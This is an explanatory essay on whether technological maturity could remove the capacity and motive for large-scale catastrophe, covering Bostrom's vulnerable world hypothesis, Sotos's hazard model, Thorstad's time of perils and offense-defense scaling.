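# Whether technological maturity could eliminate the capacity and the motive for large-scale harm

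## What does it mean to say that technology could end large-scale harm?

Technological maturity is a hypothetical condition in which a civilisation has acquired nearly every useful capability that the laws of nature allow. Some futurists expect such a civilisation to be safe from self-inflicted catastrophe, because none of its members could cause one or none would want to. Others think that destructive power may keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances, so safety would depend on the morals and institutions of whoever holds that power. The question belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning dangers that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The answer affects whether the present danger is a phase that humanity has to get through or something people will always have to manage.

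### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He also conjectures that a civilisation will in time obtain every capability that physics allows, provided it does not stop doing research. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a short entry on this idea, *Technological completion conjecture*. A civilisation with near-complete control over nature can build almost any weapon, defence or medicine that could exist. The definition concerns only what a civilisation is able to do, and leaves open who controls these abilities and whether anyone uses them well.

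Large-scale harm, by Bostrom's definition, means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is high. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined, and that world output fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. He still set the threshold well short of extinction, because he wanted to know how bad a disaster would have to be to justify drastic changes in policing and world government, and he thought a disaster short of extinction could justify them. Other writers have only extinction or existential catastrophe in mind, so a world that is safe by their standard could still suffer large-scale harm in Bostrom's sense.

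Capacity is an actor's ability to cause large-scale harm despite all defences and preventive measures. Someone with a deadly virus may lack this capacity in a world where every building sterilises its air. Motive is whatever would lead an actor to use the capacity on purpose, whether the harm is an end in itself (a sect that wants to end the world) or a means (a government that wants to strike before its enemy does).

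### How strong is the claim?

The strongest claim is that technological maturity by itself removes the capacity or the motive for large-scale harm, so that any civilisation that reaches it is safe, whatever its laws, habits and rulers. A weaker claim is that maturity makes this likely, because a mature civilisation could protect itself with few resources and would have good reasons to do so. The weakest claim is that maturity only makes it possible, because the tools would exist but somebody would still have to decide to use them.

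These claims need very different support. One plausible case of a mature civilisation that destroys itself would refute the strong form, while one workable design for a safe civilisation would establish the weakest. They differ mostly in that the weakest form concerns what a civilisation can do and the strong form concerns what it will do. The definition of maturity doesn't settle what a civilisation will do, so anyone who holds the strong form needs a further argument, for instance that defence naturally takes fewer resources than attack at the limit of technology, or that rich and well-informed beings have no use for mass killing.

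Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, counting institutional designs, organisational techniques and even ideologies as technologies. In that sense the strong claim is close to trivial, because anything that ended large-scale harm, including a good constitution, would count as a technology. The dispute is substantive only if "technology" means machines, materials, medicines and software, and excludes morals and institutions.

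### Four ways to be safe

An actor who might do terrible harm can fail to do it for four reasons.

- The actor lacks the means. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and as far as anyone knows no group other than a state has ever had one.
- Somebody blocks the means. Police who watch closely enough can intercept a plotter who has begun to prepare an attack.
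- The actor has no wish to do it. Finland and Sweden do not lie awake over each other's armed forces.
- Other interests outweigh the wish. By the mid-1960s each superpower could probably have absorbed a nuclear attack and still destroyed the attacker, so that even a leader who wanted the other side gone had a strong reason to hold back.

Scarce means and blocked means both take away the capacity for large-scale harm, while goodwill and deterrence reduce the motive. The world now relies on a mix of all four. Scarce uranium keeps private persons from nuclear weapons, deterrence restrains the nuclear powers, and goodwill keeps the peace between many neighbours. Such a mix can protect well, but large-scale harm needs only one actor whom none of the four restrains. The strong claim is, in effect, that there is no such actor at technological maturity. The next section takes up the quantitative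 question of how small the remaining chance must be for "safe" to be the right word.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technique. Once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

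He illustrates what a black ball might look like by rewriting the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. In his version, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough to set one off. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because others would have had the same idea. If physics had been banned, every dismissed physicist would have tried to guess why, and glass and batteries were already everywhere. Among the many people able to destroy a city, some would have done it out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion, or out of curiosity.

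The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one such ball. Put more carefully, continued development will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
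- Limited global governance. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that they include more than one person in a million whom the threat of punishment would not deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Such people pose little danger while the means of mass destruction are scarce, but they become the main danger once those means are common.

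He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into types, each with a nickname.

| Type | Nickname | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation |
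| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A new technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause devastation by accident |

Only Type-1 requires people with monstrous aims. In Type-2a, an ordinary motive, such as the fear of being hit first, is enough to cause the harm. In Type-2b and Type-0, nobody deliberately uses a capacity for large-scale harm, so a civilisation without malice could still be devastated by either. The strangelets in Type-0's nickname are hypothetical particles, created in a physics experiment, that would turn ordinary matter, and eventually the planet, into something else. Hidden errors like the one in Type-0 have happened on a smaller scale. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute nothing.

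Type-0 is also where the hopeful claim looks most secure. A mature civilisation has few discoveries left to make, so it faces few surprises, but it had to risk them with every earlier discovery.

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the easy-nukes story, the dangerous period begins when somebody finds the easy method and ends when people can afford to stop such explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no protection is possible and civilisation does not lose the knowledge, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A person can therefore accept both the vulnerable world hypothesis and the hopeful claim, because the urn may contain a black ball and, further down, a white one that neutralises it. The two positions conflict only over permanent vulnerabilities, where, in Bostrom's phrase, destruction has the advantage "even at technological maturity". Bostrom does not claim to know that any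 exist. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### Technological adolescence

The idea that a civilisation passes through a dangerous early stage is older than this literature. It owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan and the search for signals from other worlds. In Cosmic Search, a magazine devoted to that search, Sagan estimated that the galaxy holds around a million technical civilisations, and argued that a single message from one of them would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence". Such a message would not show how likely survival is. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, the last episode of his television series *Cosmos*, Sagan wondered whether the lack of obvious signals means that civilisations like ours rush into self-destruction.

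Other astronomers have gone further and drawn conclusions about the moral character of old civilisations. In *Counting on Beauty*, an essay on how to compose interstellar messages, Lemarchand (2008) argues that the combination of superior science and inferior morals is "dynamically unstable" and ends in self-destruction, perhaps within 100,000 to a million years. On this view, a civilisation in its technological adolescence must become socially responsible or perish, so any old civilisation must have learned to live in peace. Lemarchand expects such civilisations to extend the same goodwill to other planets.

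This argument gives some reason to expect that the civilisations one meets will be ethical, but no reason to think that technology makes civilisations safe, because it only describes which ones survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred civilisations acquire the means to destroy themselves, and that ten are ethical and ninety are not. Nine of the ethical ones survive, and one of the others. A visitor to the ten survivors would find nine of them ethical and might conclude that civilisations become good as they advance. But ninety of the hundred are dead, and advancing made none of them better or safer. A young civilisation that wants to know its own chances needs the overall survival rate, ten in a hundred, which it can't learn by studying the survivors' morals.

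A civilisation's survival is also weak evidence that it is ethical. It might last because a tyranny watches everyone, because defence happens to be easy in its circumstances, or because it has been lucky. Lemarchand's premise excludes these possibilities without argument. A civilisation that is peaceful at home can also harm others. Bostrom remarks that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. And there are no real cases to examine, since nobody has yet found an old civilisation.

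One detail in Lemarchand's essay counts against the strong claim. He expects older civilisations to tell younger ones very little about science and technology, for fear of giving them the means to destroy themselves. If advanced technology brought safety, it would be kinder to send all of it at once. In his account, morals protect civilisations from the dangers of technology.

### Who holds what

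The best-known short case for optimism comes from Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk and advanced AI. In a comment quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the "time of perils" (a limited period of unusually high risk), he argues that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. This is the middle version of the claim, the one that says "likely", and it measures safety by existential catastrophe rather than by Bostrom's lower bar. Shulman relies on political agreements as well as hardware, including treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction that AI police would enforce. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, argues that advanced production could create such abundance that rivals would gain far more from cooperating than from fighting over shares. David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher,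 puts his hope in changing people through biotechnology, which he thinks could abolish suffering and deepen empathy.

Some writers doubt that technology is enough. Bostrom holds that being able to survive black balls in general would require far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold that human moral psychology has fallen behind human power and needs deliberate improvement. *The discount rate is not zero*, the essay on which Shulman commented, takes the opposite view to his. It argues that old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and the barriers to using them keep falling. Economists have a version of the same worry. A ministerial speech published in May by the Australian Treasury (2026) argued that today's economies may have a built-in tendency to produce new means of doing harm more readily than protection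 against them.

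## How could a threshold of safety be specified?

A safety threshold is the point after which the chance of large-scale harm falls below a stated level and stays there. Locating it requires turning facts about people and weapons into a probability. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos does this with two numbers. He estimated how long civilisations that can signal between the stars survive, but his method works equally well for extinction or large-scale harm.

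### Capacity and motive as numbers

E is the number of actors (persons, groups or states) who control some means of ending civilisation. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. Sotos assumes that both numbers stay constant, that every actor has the same P, that the actors decide independently, and that the first use ends civilisation.

One actor goes a year without using the weapon with probability 1 − P. All E actors do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and for y years in a row with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this last expression equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP) for small P. The mean is longer, about 1/(EP), because a few civilisations last a very long time. The product EP is roughly the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe given that none has occurred yet.

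E corresponds closely to capacity. Sotos counts only actors who can both obtain and deliver the weapon, and he treats good defences as lowering E. Although the design of nuclear bombs is fairly well known, he puts today's E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median lifespan of 1,000 years with those two actors, each must have a P of no more than 0.00035.

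P matches motive less closely, because it covers every reason an actor might set off the weapon, including incompetence and faulty equipment. Removing all wish to destroy would therefore lower P, but not to zero. The philosopher Torres (2016) distinguishes "agents of terror" from "agents of error" and sees no apparent connection between good character and avoiding mistakes. Torres imagines a world of ten billion people where only 500 have a doomsday button, and each of them has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within the decade is 99 per cent. Even though nobody in this civilisation means any harm, its median survival, in Sotos's terms, is less than a year and a half.

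The strong claim, that technological maturity by itself ends large-scale harm, means that maturity brings E or P to zero. Weaker claims require only that the product of E and P be small. If the number of capable actors (E) grows a thousandfold, the level of safety stays the same as long as each actor becomes a thousand times less likely to act (P).

### A million actors

In Sotos's most worrying example, hospitals one day treat cancer with viruses written for each patient. If the world had as many hospitals per head as the European Union, it would have about 200,000, perhaps employing a million people who might engineer viruses every working day. Suppose each of these people could make a virus that ends civilisation, and that P is one in a billion, which Sotos calls optimistic. EP is then one in a thousand, the median survival time is about 700 years, and the risk over a century is between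 9 and 10 per cent.

To bring the risk down to 1 per cent a century with the same million actors, each actor's annual chance of using the weapon, P, must satisfy 1,000,000 × 100 × P = 0.01, so P is about one in ten billion. At that rate, if everyone alive today had the weapon, someone would use it less than once a year on average. Even with a risk of 1 per cent a century, median survival would be only about 7,000 years.

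To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical publications, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 publications with over 1.5 million different author names, nearly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more publications. This is a loose proxy, because no published technique is known to end civilisation, and Sotos himself says that far fewer of these authors engineer organisms. He measured the pool of people who might be able to use such a technique if somebody found one. He has no comparable data for P and simply tries out values.

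| Actors (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | Risk over a century | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | 7% | 1,000 years |
| 500 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | 1.4 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 83% | 39 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 9.5% | 700 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 7,000 years |

The work builds on an earlier simulation by the mathematician Joshua Cooper. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Cooper argues that any species able to reach space will also learn to rewrite its own genetics, and will die out when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. As Sotos reports it, the simulation starts with ten billion people, and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. Each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. The population took a mean of 8,000 years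 to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counts as extinction.

The estimate of eight thousand years assumes ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a release in a given year. That makes about 1,000 releases in the first year, or one every nine hours, and most of humanity would be dead within weeks. The species could then survive because a few hundred thousand people would produce only one release every few decades, which is about how long a population growing by 2 per cent a year takes to double. This species lasts for millennia by Cooper's standard, but it probably suffers large-scale harm on the first day by Bostrom's, which is the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

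### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real actors do not decide independently, because they imitate one another, join the same movements and fight in the same wars. This need not increase the risk. The chance that at least one of E actors strikes in a given year cannot exceed E times P, and when that product is small, independent actors come very close to this maximum. If a million actors with a P of one in a billion always acted together or not at all, the yearly risk would be one in a billion instead of one in a thousand. But P is easy to underestimate, because a war or a new ideology can raise everyone's P at once, and a figure taken from quiet years will then be too low.

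Actors also differ, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. Suppose there are a million actors with an average P of one in a million. If they are all alike, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the year. If 999,999 are harmless and one is certain to act, the average is the same but the chance of survival is zero. Sotos gives the example of somebody who acquires the skill in order to end civilisation. Such people may be very rare in the population but still be found among the actors, because they have a reason to acquire the skill. A survey showing that biologists are gentle on average would therefore be of little use. If Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, even a random group of a million actors would contain, on average, more than one such person.

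Uncertainty about a rate that all actors share has the opposite effect. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year. At that rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much weight to give the distant future. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent per year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37 per cent. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should put the chance of survival at about 18 per cent, the average of the two results. Calculating from the average of the two rates would give only 0.4 per cent. The first method gives a higher figure because almost all of the chance of long survival comes from the possibility that the low rate is correct.

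That result describes what an ignorant observer should expect, but it doesn't reduce the actual risk. If Stern's estimate is right, the civilisation will very probably be gone in 10,000 years, whatever its members believed. A reliable safety threshold should therefore hold even if the high estimates are correct.

E is also unlikely to stay constant, because skills spread and populations grow. With Sotos's correction for growth, the 700-year median for a million actors falls to about 135 years if their number rises by 2 per cent a year. He adds that defences could lower E but doubts that they would keep pace with a succession of new attacks.

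### Why a low hazard rate is not enough

Suppose a civilisation reduces its hazard rate to one in a million per year and holds it there. It has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten million. Over unlimited time, any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain.

Lasting survival is possible only if the hazard rate, added up over all future years, comes to a finite total, H. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year, a thousand times higher than in the previous example, but falls smoothly and halves every 50 years, H is about 0.072 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 93 per cent. A civilisation that starts in much greater danger can thus have far better prospects, provided that the danger keeps shrinking quickly.

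A declining rate does not prevent eventual catastrophe unless it declines fast enough. If the rate again begins at 0.1 per cent and halves in 50 years, but each further halving takes twice as long as the one before, then every halving adds the same amount to the total. The total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Even so, this civilisation has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which is better than its chance under the constant rate of one in a million. Which of the two is safer therefore depends on the period considered.

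The philosopher Toby Ord built this reasoning into his idea of existential security, which he defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post, quotes his numerical example. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be slightly over 90 per cent. Ord compares the total risk to a budget that has to last for the whole future, so each generation may use only a small part.

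The same post points out that the risk need not keep falling forever if the future is finite. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 per cent. That is ten billion times lower than a risk of 1 per cent per century, so this exception helps only a civilisation that is already almost perfectly safe.

### What maturity does to the total

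Some risks come from a single change, such as the first test of a new kind of weapon or the first release of a superintelligent machine. Others continue for as long as a condition lasts, such as keeping an arsenal on alert. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this distinction, which it takes from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, to argue that assuming a constant yearly rate of risk exaggerates the long-run danger. Some suspected dangers may not exist at all; if superintelligence is impossible, for example, humanity doesn't face a new risk from it every year.

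A mature civilisation has few discoveries left to make, so its one-off dangers add up to a fixed amount. Ord allows for this when he suggests that humanity may reach a ceiling beyond which it introduces no new technological risks.

The standing dangers persist after technology reaches its limit, when further invention can no longer reduce them. If a mature civilisation has a million actors, each with a tiny but constant P, its hazard rate stays constant and its cumulative hazard grows for ever. To prevent this, it needs E or P to be exactly zero, or some improvement that continues without new technology, such as better upbringing, stronger institutions or the spread of people to places that no single attack can reach. Anyone who expects maturity alone to bring lasting safety must therefore explain why the standing dangers fall to zero, or very nearly so, at the limit.

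### How short a danger, and how low a risk afterwards?

The philosopher David Thorstad reached related conditions from a different starting point. Many writers on existential risk believe that the risk is very high this century and that reducing it therefore has astronomical value. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. If the risk stays at 20 per cent every century, humanity's expected future is worth only four times the value of a single century. Removing all of this century's risk would add at most the value of one century, because the risk would return in the next.

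High present risk is compatible with astronomical value only if the present is a time of perils followed by lasting low risk. Thorstad calculates the value of an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. He assumes that risk stays at 20 per cent per century for N centuries, then drops permanently to a lower level. He measures the action's value in centuries of human existence, and his results also appear in his later article *High risk, low reward*.

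| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of danger | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Both conditions have to hold. A later risk of 1 per cent is too high even if the danger passes in two centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the case fails whatever happens afterwards, because humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. The person should make every effort to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

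Riley Harris, in a summary of the article for the EA Forum, puts the requirement at under 50 centuries of danger and under 1 per cent risk per century afterwards. Those are outer limits, and in the table most of the value is lost well before either is reached. The lowest later risk in the table, 0.01 per cent per century, is equivalent to one in a million per year, which if constant leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. So an action can be worth 160 centuries in Thorstad's calculation even though humanity, once through the danger, would still probably perish within a million years. Thorstad also assumes that each century has the same value, and the figures would rise if later centuries were better or more populous.

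Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. People who think present risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that risk will rise. He finds the proposed remedies too weak. A united humanity, for example, would care about everyone's survival rather than one country's, but several countries already have at least 5 per cent of the world's population. Unity would multiply their stake in survival by at most twenty, while cutting risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a 2,000-fold reduction. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of unity, which would also remove some of the armed rivals who make the world dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) offer a more hopeful mechanism, in which rising wealth makes a society willing to pay more for safety.

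### Replies to Thorstad

Critics often complain that Thorstad leaves out the main reason for expecting a time of perils. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by giving a single entity enough control to manage every other risk, because it raises too many questions for one paper. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that most people who believe in a time of perils do so because of AI, so Thorstad was attacking a weakened version of their view. Another commenter defended the omission, saying the article is already useful because it shows how much depends on the hypothesis. Both are right. Thorstad's conditions stand whatever one thinks of AI, but his conclusion that nobody will meet them is incomplete without addressing the AI argument.

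*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that certainty is unnecessary. Its author gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a 5 per cent chance of an immensely long future makes the expected length of the future very large. The mathematics is sound, but the author calls this estimate a subjective judgement, so the argument persuades only those who share it. Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50 per cent likely to reach a robustly safe state.

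The research organisation Rethink Priorities is more sceptical. Its report on the AI version of the time of perils lists 18 premises that the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority may need, including that AI with the right goals could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. The organisation thinks a low credence in the whole case, perhaps below 1 per cent, is reasonable. This figure is not directly comparable with Shulman's, because the case also requires that the future be good and that a particular kind of moral theory be true. Rethink Priorities describes the premises as placeholders, some of which may be unnecessary, and allows that there may be ways out of the danger without AI. Doubts about these premises can therefore make one route to safety look unlikely without showing that every route is. Nobody in this exchange has derived a probability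 from evidence, and the estimates differ so widely that they mostly reflect the temperaments of the people who made them.

### Writing the specification

A mature civilisation could, for example, be called safe if the chance of any person, organisation, state or AI system causing the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity is below 1 per cent in the next century and below 10 per cent over the next million years. This definition involves choices about which actors to include, how much harm to count, what probabilities to accept and what periods to consider.

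The choice of harm can change whether a civilisation counts as safe, as it does for Cooper's lingering species. A threshold set as a percentage of humanity also changes in meaning as humanity spreads. If people lived on ten equally populous planets, the loss of one would kill 10 per cent of them and fall short of Bostrom's threshold, even if billions died. A definition that covers only harm by a single culprit will miss Bostrom's "worse global warming", where many small harms add up. No individual in such a world could end civilisation alone, so Sotos's E might be zero shortly before the collapse.

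A threshold must specify both a level of risk and a period. Even a risk of 1 per cent per century leaves practically no chance of survival over a million years. The million-year condition in the example is far more demanding, and with a million actors it requires an average P of about one in ten trillion. A shorter period may be more useful for practical planning. Sotos suggests comparing how long a weapon's risk takes to reach 1 per cent with how long a defence takes to develop. With 10,000 actors and a P of one in ten million, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years, so a vaccine programme that takes twenty years would be too late to meet that standard.

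The specification must also define which actors count. Sotos allows E to include states and machine intelligences as well as people. Fear of retaliation has helped restrain states but may not deter a suicidal individual, so a single P for both is hard to defend. AI systems are hard to count. A million copies of one program could be a million actors, but if they share a fault they may all fail at the same time, which makes them more like one actor operating in many places. The number of AI systems could also grow much faster than any human population.

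Weapons that have not been invented yet are harder to account for. Sotos's method can add up the risks from several technologies, each with its own E and P, but only if somebody can list those technologies. A civilisation that has not reached maturity therefore needs a safety margin for inventions it has not foreseen, and there is no agreed way to calculate one. At full maturity the list would in principle be complete, which is an advantage of making the claim about maturity rather than an earlier stage.

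Finally, someone has to be able to tell that the threshold has been passed. A record free of catastrophes is weak evidence of this. By the statistical rule of three, after T years without a catastrophe one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly hazard is below about 3/T. Showing from the record alone that the risk is no higher than 1 per cent a century would therefore take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because any civilisation able to examine its past must have survived so far.

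The evidence would have to come from the parts of the calculation instead. Inspectors could count the actors with access to dangerous means, test the defences with staged attacks, and record accidents and failed plots. These tests would provide more evidence about E than about P. Inspectors can check whether an air filter stops a given virus, but no examination of a person could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of mass murder from one in ten billion. A civilisation that relied on its members' good intentions could therefore be safe but unable to know it.

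## Could defences come to outmatch every weapon?

Inspectors can test defences more easily than intentions. If every defence held, nobody could cause large-scale harm, even if they wanted to. Whether defences can become that good depends partly on engineering and partly on what physics and biology allow an attacker to do.

### Shulman's reasons for optimism

Shulman gives seven reasons for his forecast that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero:

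- Wealth and technology make people safe from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation, present everywhere, stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter that follows.
- Cheap local production makes supply chains short enough to regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space survive disasters that strike one place.
- AI systems with the right goals block attacks by those with the wrong ones.
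- Advanced technology keeps policies stable, for instance when AI police enforce treaties.

The biological defences work by interrupting the spread of a pathogen, which has to get from one body to the next through air, water, food, touch or an animal. Detectors reveal it early, barriers such as filters and masks block it, and sterilisation kills it on the way, all without anyone needing to know who released it or why.

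In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would dim the sun, and harvests could fail for years even in countries that were not bombed. A rich enough country could grow food under lamps instead. A person's food supplies about 100 watts on average. If lamps and crops turn 1 per cent of electricity into food energy, feeding eight billion people this way takes about 700 petawatt-hours a year. Humanity now uses about 200 in total, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Humanity therefore can't feed everyone this way today, but a civilisation with ten times as much energy could.

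Local production helps with recovery. A modern factory depends on parts from several continents, so losing a few regions can stop production in all the others. If general-purpose machines could make most goods from common materials and a digital design, any surviving town could rebuild its industry. Shulman compares this to information goods, which people can copy from a single surviving original. The same machines might also let a small group make weapons without buying from a supplier who could notice, which would weaken the protection that scarce materials now give.

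These defences do more to prevent existential catastrophe than to prevent large-scale harm. Food grown under lamps saves people in neutral countries from starvation, but it does not protect the people being bombed. A nuclear war that killed 1.2 billion people would reach Bostrom's threshold even if every survivor had enough to eat. Shulman proposes treaties to deal with the bombs themselves, but no physical defence against them.

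### Active shields and defensive acceleration

Drexler proposed a more ambitious defence, "active shields", in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He feared microscopic machines that copy themselves out of ordinary materials and spread faster than people can respond. The shields would be swarms of equally small machines that patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Their designers would build in limits so that nobody could easily turn a shield into a weapon. In a 2004 article, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that advanced manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so engineers can avoid a runaway accident by never building any. Somebody could still build them to cause harm, so the case for a shield now depends more on the risk of an attack than on the risk of an accident.

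An active shield, which is still speculative, would have to be in place before an attack and tell dangerous objects from harmless ones. Immune systems sometimes get this wrong and attack the body they protect, and a shield that covered the planet could do the same on a much larger scale. Whoever decided what the shield treated as dangerous would also hold great power. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a related but more modest idea, also speculative, from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the company Red Queen Bio. He imagines wearable devices that detect a threat in the surroundings and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time.

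Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a programme for favouring defence in a November 2023 essay. He calls it d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technologies that protect people, such as systems that clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information, and should favour those that work without a central authority. His reasoning is partly political, as he thinks that people can live safely without a strong ruler where defence is easy.

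Even Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, doesn't rely on it alone. In a January 2025 follow-up, he added two measures in case defence falls behind. The first is legal liability for harm done with AI. The second, to be used if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give defenders more time.

It is also unclear who would pay for defences. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Buterin wants markets to reward protective technology but has not worked out how to make them do so. Much protection is a public good. Cleaning the air in a shared room, for example, protects everyone in it, including those who paid nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the expense to others.

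### How the balance changes as both sides invest

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when attackers and defenders both grow richer and better equipped, in many conflicts the attacker gains first and the defender later.

Their clearest example concerns "zero days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system have N flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker spends A units and the defender spends D. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's expected number of zero days is

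S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. For a system with ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Share of flaws missed | Zero days if the attacker spends the same | Zero days if the attacker spends twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
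| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Past five units of effort each, the defender has found over half the flaws, and the attacker increasingly finds ones the defender has already repaired. At ten units no unrepaired flaws remain, so even a thousand times as much effort would not help the attacker.

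Walls work in a similar way. An attacker can march around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling its length does far more than double its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point holds it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps for the attacker to use.
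- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

The hope that maturity brings safety depends mostly on the second condition, which requires a finite number of points to cover and a defence that can cover them all at once. Missile defence probably fails this test. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its missile and the defender fires two at each missile, one missile in a hundred gets through. On average, an attack with 100 missiles then lands one hit, and an attack with 10,000 lands a hundred, even though the defender has also fired a hundred times as many interceptors. To keep hits from rising with the size of the attack, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors around the target, and the interceptors would start to hit one another. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers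 in turn.

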